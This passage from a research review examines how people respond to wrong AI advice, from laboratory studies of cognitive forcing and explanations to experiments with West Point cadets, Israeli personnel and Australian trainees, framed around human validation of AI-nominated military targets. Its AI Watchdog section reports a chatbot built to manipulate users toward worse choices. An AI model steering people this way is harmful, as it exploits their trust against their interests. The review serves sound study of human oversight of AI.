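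Some people were much more likely than others to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the first experiment, each standard deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while higher scores on a short intelligence test were associated with lower odds. People with a high need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. Participants rated their trust after the task, so the task may have affected their ratings.

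The Wharton experiments did not score "I don't know" as an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. In target validation, admitting ignorance often leads somebody to order the noon flight.

### The judge-first procedure

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical judge-first sequence. Participants first see the facts of the case, here a profile of a person, then make a prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Only after that do they see the AI's prediction, with an explanation in ordinary language. To show that they have read the explanation, they have to pick out the features that the AI highlighted. They then predict again and rate their confidence again. The difference between the first and second answers measures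 how far the advice moved them.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared this order with the usual one. The usual order was modelled on the use of RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They reportedly disagree with it in 3.2 per cent of cases, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend.

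In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The others gave their own verdict first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

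The AI was wrong in the third case. Before seeing its advice, 66.2 per cent of the judge-first group reached the right verdict, compared with 36.8 per cent of the advice-first group, who had already seen it. The advice-first group did better in the first two cases, where the AI was right, with 63.2 per cent judging both correctly, compared with 35.1 per cent of the people who judged them unaided.

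Most of the benefit disappeared once participants saw the AI's wrong rating. At that point, 43.2 per cent of the judge-first group chose the right verdict, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group agreed with the AI (10 of 74 in the judge-first group and 15 of 76 in the other). By subtraction, 32 and 35 people chose "medium probability of guilt", the only other option, which the experiment counted as inaccurate. For an officer validating a target, becoming unsure might be an improvement if it means asking for more evidence. If the form offers only approval and refusal, the outcome depends on which of them doubtful officers choose.

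In a second, preregistered experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer testimony. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's rating and 18.1 among those who had not. Wrong advice therefore shifted people's judgement even in easy cases, but not far enough to reverse the average verdict.

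In a judge-first procedure, the operator makes a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. If only the operator's final answer counts, wrong advice can undo what the procedure gained. A force could prevent this by having the software store the first answer and pass every disagreement between it and the AI to a second reader, though settling the disagreements would take time.

Other evidence on final answers is more favourable. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the estimate first or not at all.

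Committing to an answer could also make people cling to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether they or the AI had been right. The analysis was exploratory and compared confident answers with hesitant ones, so it doesn't show that recording an answer causes stubbornness. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that people often discount advice that is far from their own first estimate, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. Where people do discount such advice, a judge-first procedure will also lead a force to reject some sound nominations.

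### Cognitive forcing

The standard experiment on cognitive forcing, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the key ingredient correctly three times in four. Participants could spot its errors by checking its list of recognised ingredients, which left out the key ingredient when the AI was wrong.

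Two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation together, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three used cognitive forcing. The first showed the suggestion only if participants clicked a button. The second had participants make their own judgement before seeing the suggestion. The third made them wait 30 seconds while it displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

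When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under cognitive forcing and 49 per cent for people without any AI. Forcing thus recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It also reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64 to 48 per cent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a judge-first procedure to a simple wait.

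Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants chose the correct ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. As the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72 to about 67 per cent. This calculation is rough and has wide margins of error, but it suggests that part of the benefit came from participants rejecting advice more often. A military that regards a wrongful strike as several times worse than a missed ammunition store might accept that trade-off.

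Users liked the forcing designs less and rated them as more complex. The more a person liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a bad way to choose between interfaces. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition. That was true for the complete task, in which participants also had to find the best replacement. For spotting the key ingredient alone, which is closer to target validation, people with a low need for cognition gained almost as much (from 9 to 26 per cent, compared with 8 to 29 per cent for those with a high need).

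Later evidence is mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 participants made choices with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example towards a worse-rated, more expensive hotel. A second program monitored the conversation and displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation. Some participants could simply dismiss the warning, while others were required to write a response. Without any intervention, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. The plain warning reduced this to 53.7 per cent. The rate with the written response was 63.0 per cent, which was not significantly different from either of the other two.

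This result is a reason not to assume that more effort means more protection, but with only about 30 people in each condition, it doesn't show that the written response did harm. The experiment also didn't measure how often people turned down good recommendations. The plain warning changed what people did without making them any more likely to notice the manipulation, and four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. People given the warning made fewer commission errors, but they were responding to a second machine, and *AI Watchdog* itself describes such a monitor as another layer of persuasion. A warning of this kind could make targeting safer while doing little for an operator's cognitive autonomy.

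*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, points to research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and to "alert fatigue" among physicians. Forcing also takes time. If five analysts with 2,400 minutes between them had to wait 30 seconds on each of 1,000 nominations, they would spend 500 of those minutes waiting, more than one analyst's full shift. The wait is presumably meant for reading the folder, but after a few days they might also use it to check their messages.

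### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation should help an operator see where the tool went wrong, if the operator checks its reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often treat the explanation as a sign of general competence instead. Their results are consistent with this, since nearly everyone made the wrong choice when an explanation omitted a plainly visible ingredient. Romeo and Conti (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They argue that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They consider user engagement the most promising place to intervene, because people who work harder to verify recommendations are less complacent about wrong ones.

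In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues used a board-game task called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, yet they made people faster and often more accurate. Automation bias and higher accuracy can occur together, as with the invented reviewer who adopted half of the tool's verdicts and became more accurate overall. Evaluators would have approved the explanations if they had measured accuracy and speed, but rejected them if they had looked only at how people responded to wrong advice.

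*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, and two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* suggest when it holds. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of weighted links. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial explanation that left them some of the work. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

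Checking is easy in both tasks, because anyone can add up the lengths along a path or apply a stated grammar rule to a sentence. An operator can't check a nomination this way using the explanation "heavy trucks arrive at night and stay less than an hour", because a bakery's deliveries would also fit it. A nominating tool's explanation is probably most useful if it points the operator to something they can look up, such as the date of each photograph and the sources that the tool did not use.

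Displaying the AI's confidence has weaker support. In the experiment with meals, the design that stated the AI's confidence did no better than the one with the explanation alone. Shaw and Nave suggest confidence scores as a light way to make people think, but did not test them. A different approach is to tell users how often a tool fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this in three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and reports that warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. One experiment examined whether emphasising the percentage of wrong recommendations affected how people interpreted the information. A score of 0.87 for Building 114 could likewise be shown as "about one in eight nominations like this is wrong", if about 87% of nominations with that score are correct, which an operator can't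 tell from the score alone.

### Counter-arguments and separate evidence

Software could also present the case against its own nomination, or set out the evidence on both sides and leave the verdict to the operator. Claims that this works can rest on weaker evidence than they seem to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, states that making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance. It appears to cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues, whose designs showed the AI's advice only when users clicked a button, after they had given their own answer, or after a delay. None of these designs asked users to think of reasons against the advice.

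Research on conversational advice is the nearest substitute. A chatbot can answer objections and compare alternatives. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites work in which such exchanges led to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations did, as well as work in which they led to overreliance when the AI was wrong. A fluent chatbot can presumably dispel well-founded doubts as well as raise them.

The error model gives a further reason for caution, because software that writes both the nomination and the case against it draws on the same folder for each. For Building 114, a good counter-argument could include the valuable point that all six photographs were taken at night, which requires no new evidence. It could include the photograph of people queuing with flour sacks only if the software searched the archive again and gave that photograph more weight than it did the first time.

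A more modest option is to present different kinds of evidence separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes an interface that shows one AI evaluation based on a listing's photographs and another based on its specifications. A targeting tool could do the same with satellite images and phone data. A single score of 0.87 may combine a very suspicious image with phone data that look like those of an ordinary shop, and an operator who sees both evaluations can investigate why they differ. Agreement between them means little, though, if they share a source.

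### When the pair does worse than the machine

The main objection to all of these measures is that the human check may not be worth improving. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of many experiments. It distinguishes augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either the people or the AI alone. On average, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so there was no synergy.

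In the experiment with meals, people alone found the right ingredient 42 per cent of the time, people with AI about 57 per cent, and the AI alone 75 per cent. Even with cognitive forcing, people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, so removing the humans would have been the best choice if only accuracy mattered. Applied to targeting, the argument would be that once a tool recognises ammunition stores better than its operators do, their overrides do more harm than good.

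Accuracy counts every error equally, so if a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed weapons store, a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having. The reviewer must, however, stop enough wrong target nominations for each sound one held back, and an average over many experiments doesn't give that ratio for a particular staff and tool.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the tool and on the evidence available to the person. In the Wharton experiments, the chatbot was right about half of the time. People who had access to it, and who received rewards and feedback, got 63.3 per cent right, which was better than the chatbot but not better than people working alone. In the experiment with meals, the person and the simulated AI judged the same picture. The error model predicts a real gain when the person has information that the machine lacks, as an operator with a separate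 source would. The meta-analysis is therefore a strong argument against adding a person who only looks again at the tool's output, but a much weaker one against adding independent analysis of other evidence.

### From online volunteers to targeting staff

The machines in these experiments were wrong far more often than a military force would presumably tolerate. The error rate was a quarter in the experiment with meals, a third in the judge-first experiments and about half in the Wharton ones. Signal detection theory predicts that people miss rare errors more often, so the same measures may catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors. But people who discover that a chatbot fails half the time have good reason to distrust it, and the Wharton participants still followed it.

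The tasks were also short. Participants in the experiment with meals needed 15 minutes on average, and those in the first judge-first experiment saw only one wrong recommendation. Such data can't show whether requiring people to give a reason still makes them think in the sixth month of use, or whether by then they paste in the same sentence every time. The stakes were low. In the third Wharton experiment, participants earned only 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. A life-or-death decision might make people more careful, but it might also make them more willing to let a machine share the responsibility.

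Most participants had no training in the task, but expertise seems to reduce the harm from wrong advice without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8 per cent correctly when it was wrong. Other experiments, including some on aircraft identification, tested cadets and soldiers, who are more like the people who would use a targeting tool.

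A harder gap to close is that the experimenters knew the right answer and gave participants nearly everything they needed to find it. The missing ingredient was in the photograph, and the witness statements were on the page. An operator could study the folder on Building 114 for an hour and still approve the strike, because the decisive photograph is in another archive. These experiments measure how well people use the evidence on a screen. Testing whether a delay, a required reason or a first judgement makes them look for evidence elsewhere would need a design in which participants can request more evidence and requesting it takes time.

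## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and simulated targeting

Few experiments have given AI advice to people with military training and recorded what they did with it. These participants mostly followed the advice less readily than the online volunteers in the laboratory experiments did, and in the largest experiment they preferred a human analyst's advice to the tool's. How reassuring these results are depends on what the experimenters measured and whether participants could check the advice against something they saw themselves.

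### Aircraft identification at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* provides the most direct measurement of automation bias in a military sample. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey. All were taking a compulsory international relations course and were offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course marks. The 236 who finished took a median of 12 minutes.

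The cadets had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using a guide to three features (wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape). They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more, with part of the picture obscured. In the five harder ones, one feature could be completely hidden, so looking closely was no longer enough to determine the answer.

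After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A line of text described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or as still being tested and trained. Regardless of this description, whether the recommendation was right was random, so the AI was right about half of the time. The cadet then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. In one of the nine conditions, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

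The comparison group came from an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in 2022. They lived in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia. To match the cadets, the experimenters kept only the 702 people who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

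On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the counted trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The reported rates of rejecting correct AI advice were 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The paper concludes that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The conclusion about automation bias is sounder, because the aversion figures probably include many people who agreed with the AI.

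### What the percentages are percentages of

A regression in the same paper estimates the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are about twice the earlier ones because the regression covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. The earlier figures give the same kind of error as a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For cadets, 20 errors are 3.9 per cent of all 516 trials but 7.8 per cent of the roughly 258 in which the AI was wrong. The remaining difference is small, and the regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The regression's figures are the better measure of how often wrong advice misleads people.

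The rates of rejection are harder to interpret because they may include people who agreed with the AI. Each person judged five easier aircraft and four of the nine conditions offered AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice among the cadets and 1,560 among the public. The actual counts were 516 and 1,592, close enough to suggest that they include every such trial, even when the participant and the AI agreed from the start. The paper counts any trial as algorithm aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as averse to the algorithm.

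The last two rows of the table are estimates that use the practice scores to make a rough correction. They assume that half of the AI's advice was right and that participants' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
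| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Of these, had probably agreed with the AI already | about 199 | about 414 |
| Probably refused a correction | about 30 (6%) | about 304 (19%) |

The cadets' first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice, so 6 per cent is probably too low. If they had only been guessing, the estimate would rise to about 19 per cent, the same as for the public. On either assumption, refusing a correction was far less common than the published 44 per cent implies, though still more common than accepting a wrong answer. The paper acknowledges that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, even if they don't distrust the algorithm.

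The same correction makes the cadets look harder to mislead than the published rates suggest. Wrong advice can mislead only people who started with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often than members of the public. By these estimates, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about one time in ten, and members of the public did so about one time in three.

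### Whether training explains the difference

*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and teaching about AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is less cautious and presents the result as evidence that training works. However, the experimenters compared two groups without training either one. The groups differed in many ways, and several of those differences could have produced the result.

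The most obvious possible explanation is a difference in skill at the task. Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and the matched public scored 52 per cent in the practice round. Perhaps many didn't understand the task or weren't trying very hard. Either way, a person who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice from a supposedly tested source, and it seems harsh to call this a bias. After adjusting for practice scores, the regression still put the cadets' odds of following wrong advice at only about 0.4 times the public's. But five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have missed much of the difference in skill between the groups.

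The surveys were also three years apart. The paper argues that this matters little, since identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has barely advanced. That is debatable for people under 25. Many cadets surveyed in 2025 had presumably used chatbots for their coursework and caught them making mistakes, which few people had done in 2022. The cadets were also Americans at a selective academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries.

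The regression does not support the idea that AI teaching protected the cadets, because an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets did score higher on the index (0.41 against 0.25), and 33 of the 236 answered both of its quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of the original 9,000 adults.

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment found that automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little learning makes people overconfident and further learning corrects this. The regression looks for a straight-line relationship, so it could miss a curve that rises and then falls. If the curve is real, short courses are risky, because an hour's introduction to AI could leave operators at the point where they are most credulous.

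Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper proposes repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers, who may be more or less prone to both errors. A direct test of training would need random assignment. Half of a class could learn where a particular tool fails and the other half something unrelated, before both judged the same aircraft. Until someone does this, the case for training rests on its plausibility and on a comparison that favours it but does not separate its effect from other factors.

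Everyone in both groups also judged each aircraft before seeing any advice, so the experiment cannot show whether judging first helped. It may be one reason why wrong advice misled so few people compared with the Wharton experiments, where participants could open the chatbot before they had an answer of their own, but the tasks were too different to support a firmer conclusion. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

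### Telling people how well a tool has been tested

The description of the adviser's testing was randomly assigned, so its effect is better established than the effect of training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when its testing was described as unfinished. They changed their answers at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent). In the matched public sample, the description of testing had no detectable effect (11.7 against 11.4 per cent), although Horowitz and Kahn did find an effect among all 9,000 adults. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference.

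*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations match the system's real accuracy. In this experiment, their expectations could not have matched it, because advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and outside an experiment it is sensible to trust a tested system more. The result shows only that the description made cadets more willing to change their minds. The published rates combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the description helped cadets tell right advice from wrong.

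Defense One describes the cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence indicators, which differ from a statement about testing. The tool generates confidence scores, such as Building 114's 0.87, that vary from case to case, while a statement about testing comes from people and applies to the tool as a whole. An operator can use that statement to decide how much checking to do in general, but not to identify which of the sixty matching buildings needs it.

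A force that uses such statements would have to keep them true. The text in the experiment specified testing "under these conditions". That would no longer be true of a tool tested on desert depots in summer if a division took it to a river town in winter, but the label might well stay on it. If officers respond as the cadets did, an outdated label would make them more willing to give up their own correct judgements. A label that listed the test conditions, such as daytime images of open ground, would at least let an operator notice that all six photographs of Building 114, unlike the test images, were taken at night.

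### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, studies a situation closer to the decision about Building 114. The researchers built a replica of the interface and functions of an AI targeting tool in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the interface explained its recommendations. Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the same abstract, so this is the paper that the security technologist Bruce Schneier recommended in August.

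Shereshevsky (2026) describes the result more fully in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, which summarises what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI tool. The difference was greatest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

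Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggested that personnel might either defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human decision-makers because of AI's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors. The results favour the second possibility and count against some critics' assumption that people will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny.

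These results are less decisive than they sound because they compare two sources of advice. People can over-rely on a machine while relying on human analysts even more. Suppose an analyst and a tool each make 100 nominations, of which 60 are sound, and officers approve 85 of the analyst's nominations and 75 of the tool's. The officers prefer the analyst, but they have still approved at least 15 wrong nominations from the tool. A lower approval rate for the tool is also not necessarily algorithm aversion. If the tool is worse than an analyst at estimating civilian harm, officers are right to be more cautious about the high-casualty strikes it nominates.

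The Israeli participants approved the tool's nominations less readily when many civilians might die, which counts against a common prediction. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes "moral buffering", in which people find a painful decision easier because they can share the blame with a machine. If this were the main influence on the participants, they should have approved nominations most readily in those cases. But no one was going to blame them for an imaginary strike, so they had little need to share the blame.

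The added detail may have promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the tool's recommendations, as the abstract says, or it may have made people more willing to accept them whether right or wrong, as explanations often did in the laboratory. Greater willingness to approve the tool's nominations is an improvement only if it applies mainly to sound ones, and closing the gap between AI and human sources doesn't show that it does. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the detail consisted of three items of source data for each strike. For Building 114, the tool could supply three genuine photographs of trucks, which would make the nomination more convincing but no more likely to be right.

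The same reader reports that male participants, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If this second-hand account is accurate, it matters who is chosen as a second reader. Two officers from the same unit, grieving for the same friends, may lean towards approval in the same doubtful cases, and their errors would then be correlated even if neither saw the other's answer or the tool's score.

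### Labels on a gunner's screen

In an Australian experiment, participants decided whether to fire a weapon themselves rather than whether to approve a strike. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed film clips of about 20 seconds to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner who used a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. An unknown person then appeared, and the participant could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end.

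Each participant saw 12 clips. In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing produced a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. In the other, a man or a woman had a gun or a phone. Shooting counted as correct when the person had a rifle or gun. In some clips, boxes and labels imitated software that recognises objects on video. The labels were correct, incorrect or absent.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. The research team suspected that the footage had been too clear for anyone to need help, so after testing 54 people they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' fuller account of the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, reports that accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant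 difference. It also includes the views of the labels that participants recorded after each clip.

| Footage | Label | Correct decisions | Felt the label helped | Felt the label harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct | 78.6% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Clear | Incorrect | 75.9% | 19.4% | 34.2% |
| Clear | None | 78.2% | – | – |
| Blurred | Correct | 69.4% | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| Blurred | Incorrect | 72.2% | 22.1% | 45.2% |
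| Blurred | None | 66.7% | – | – |

The paper assigns these accuracy figures to the clips with the rifle and the camera, but their averages match the results for all clips combined.

Participants said the labels influenced them more when the picture was poor, and the research team infers that they relied on the labels more. Their accuracy doesn't confirm this, because on blurred footage it was slightly higher with wrong labels than with right ones. The team also gives a more likely explanation, which is that people approved of labels that agreed with them. Nearly one in five of those who saw a correct label on clear footage thought it had harmed their decision, presumably because it contradicted their mistaken view of the footage.

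Participants did sometimes misjudge what they saw. For a figure in military clothing, on clear footage with incorrect labels, the statistical model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he carried the rifle and 32 per cent if he carried the camera. This means about two in three participants would have shot a man with a camera, rising to four in five on blurred footage. A correct label could have been very useful here, and disregarding it would be algorithm aversion with a fatal result. However, the model estimates one average effect of labels across rifle and camera clips, so it might miss a benefit limited to the camera clips.

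Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret their results differently, as a sign that participants hesitated to shoot. They report that on clear footage people were correct 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the model and with the overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent. If half of the clips called for each decision, overall accuracy would be 82.5 per cent. The figures do fit if they are shares of the decisions people made, so that 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot. In that case, about three shots in ten hit somebody with a camera or a phone. Participants were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear.

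The finding that labels did nothing also calls for caution, because an experiment with 81 participants could easily have missed an effect of practical importance. On clear footage of the gun and the phone, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 91.9 per cent with incorrect labels and 96.5 per cent with correct ones. That difference would cut errors by more than half, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Dobos and colleagues warn against assuming that such tools will have no effect in battle, but their statement that the labels had "no real impact" is stronger than the data support.

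Dobos and colleagues told every participant before the experiment that the labels could be inaccurate, and they suggest that this may have led people to ignore them. In the laboratory experiments on tissue samples, warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. The Australian result raises the possibility that a blunt warning also makes people discard good advice. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it caused people to ignore the labels. The team also considers the possibility that people trust what they see over what a machine tells them because they have relied on their eyes all their lives.

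### What soldiers say about trust

Surveys of military attitudes are easier to run than experiments on decisions, but their results are easy to mistake for evidence about behaviour. Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) used a conjoint experiment with US military respondents, a method in which people rate hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affects the rating. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a possible war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

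Brookings' *Trust but Verify* cites an earlier finding by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Some drone operators disputed this. Like the Israeli result, the finding suggests that people become more reluctant to rely on machines as the stakes rise, but it concerns a preference between weapons, not a judgement about whether particular advice is right.

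The West Point survey recorded attitudes and decisions from the same people, so the two can be compared. Cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. Those who called it exciting outnumbered those who disagreed by 79.5 percentage points, compared with 61.6 among the public. But cadets disagreed, by a net 6.9 points, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by a net 26.6 points. Cadets and the public scored almost the same on an overall index of trust, at 0.61 and 0.59, although they followed wrong advice at very different rates. In the regression, trust did not predict who followed wrong advice, although it had in the first Wharton experiment.

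A commander therefore can't tell from a questionnaire who will catch a tool's mistakes. Attitude surveys may still help to predict whether troops will use a new tool, and if regulatory oversight does increase their trust, publishing the rules for a tool could reduce algorithm aversion. Publishing them could also make people less watchful, but a conjoint experiment can't test this because it doesn't give participants any wrong advice to catch.

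### When participants cannot check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found much more deference in simulated drone strikes. Volunteers had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under conditions that left them uncertain, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases, and they became much less accurate.

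The contrast with West Point might be due to the volunteers' lack of military training or to the evidence they were shown. In both the West Point and Australian experiments, participants who could see the object for themselves mostly kept to their own judgement. The West Point rates of following wrong advice come only from the easier aircraft, which participants could check against the guide. The experimenters left the harder aircraft out of that analysis because a feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. The Australian trainees could see the person on the screen, although they sometimes misidentified what he was carrying.

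An officer validating Building 114 is more like Holbrook's volunteers, because her photographs show the trucks but not their contents. The low rates of deference at West Point are therefore most relevant to tasks such as confirming that a vehicle in a photograph is a tank. They have little bearing on nominations based on patterns in phone records or truck movements, where the officer has no evidence of her own to check the score against.

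The experiments also left out other conditions of real targeting. The West Point cadets and the Australian trainees made each decision alone, in sessions lasting minutes, with no commander waiting for the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than individual bias, and it suggests studying this with teams in a laboratory. It also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point adviser was wrong half of the time, and after the practice round nobody told the cadets whether their answers were right, so they could not build up the trust that comes from watching a tool succeed for months.

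## Practice in medicine, aviation and airport screening

The cadets and trainee officers in these experiments used a tool for minutes, whereas radiologists, airport screeners and airline pilots work with automation for years. Their employers have tried several of the organisational measures proposed for targeting, including second readers, deliberately planted errors and practice without the tool.

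### Two readers for every mammogram

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists independently read each mammogram. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, a consensus conference or an arbiter can decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of routine screening in Germany, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

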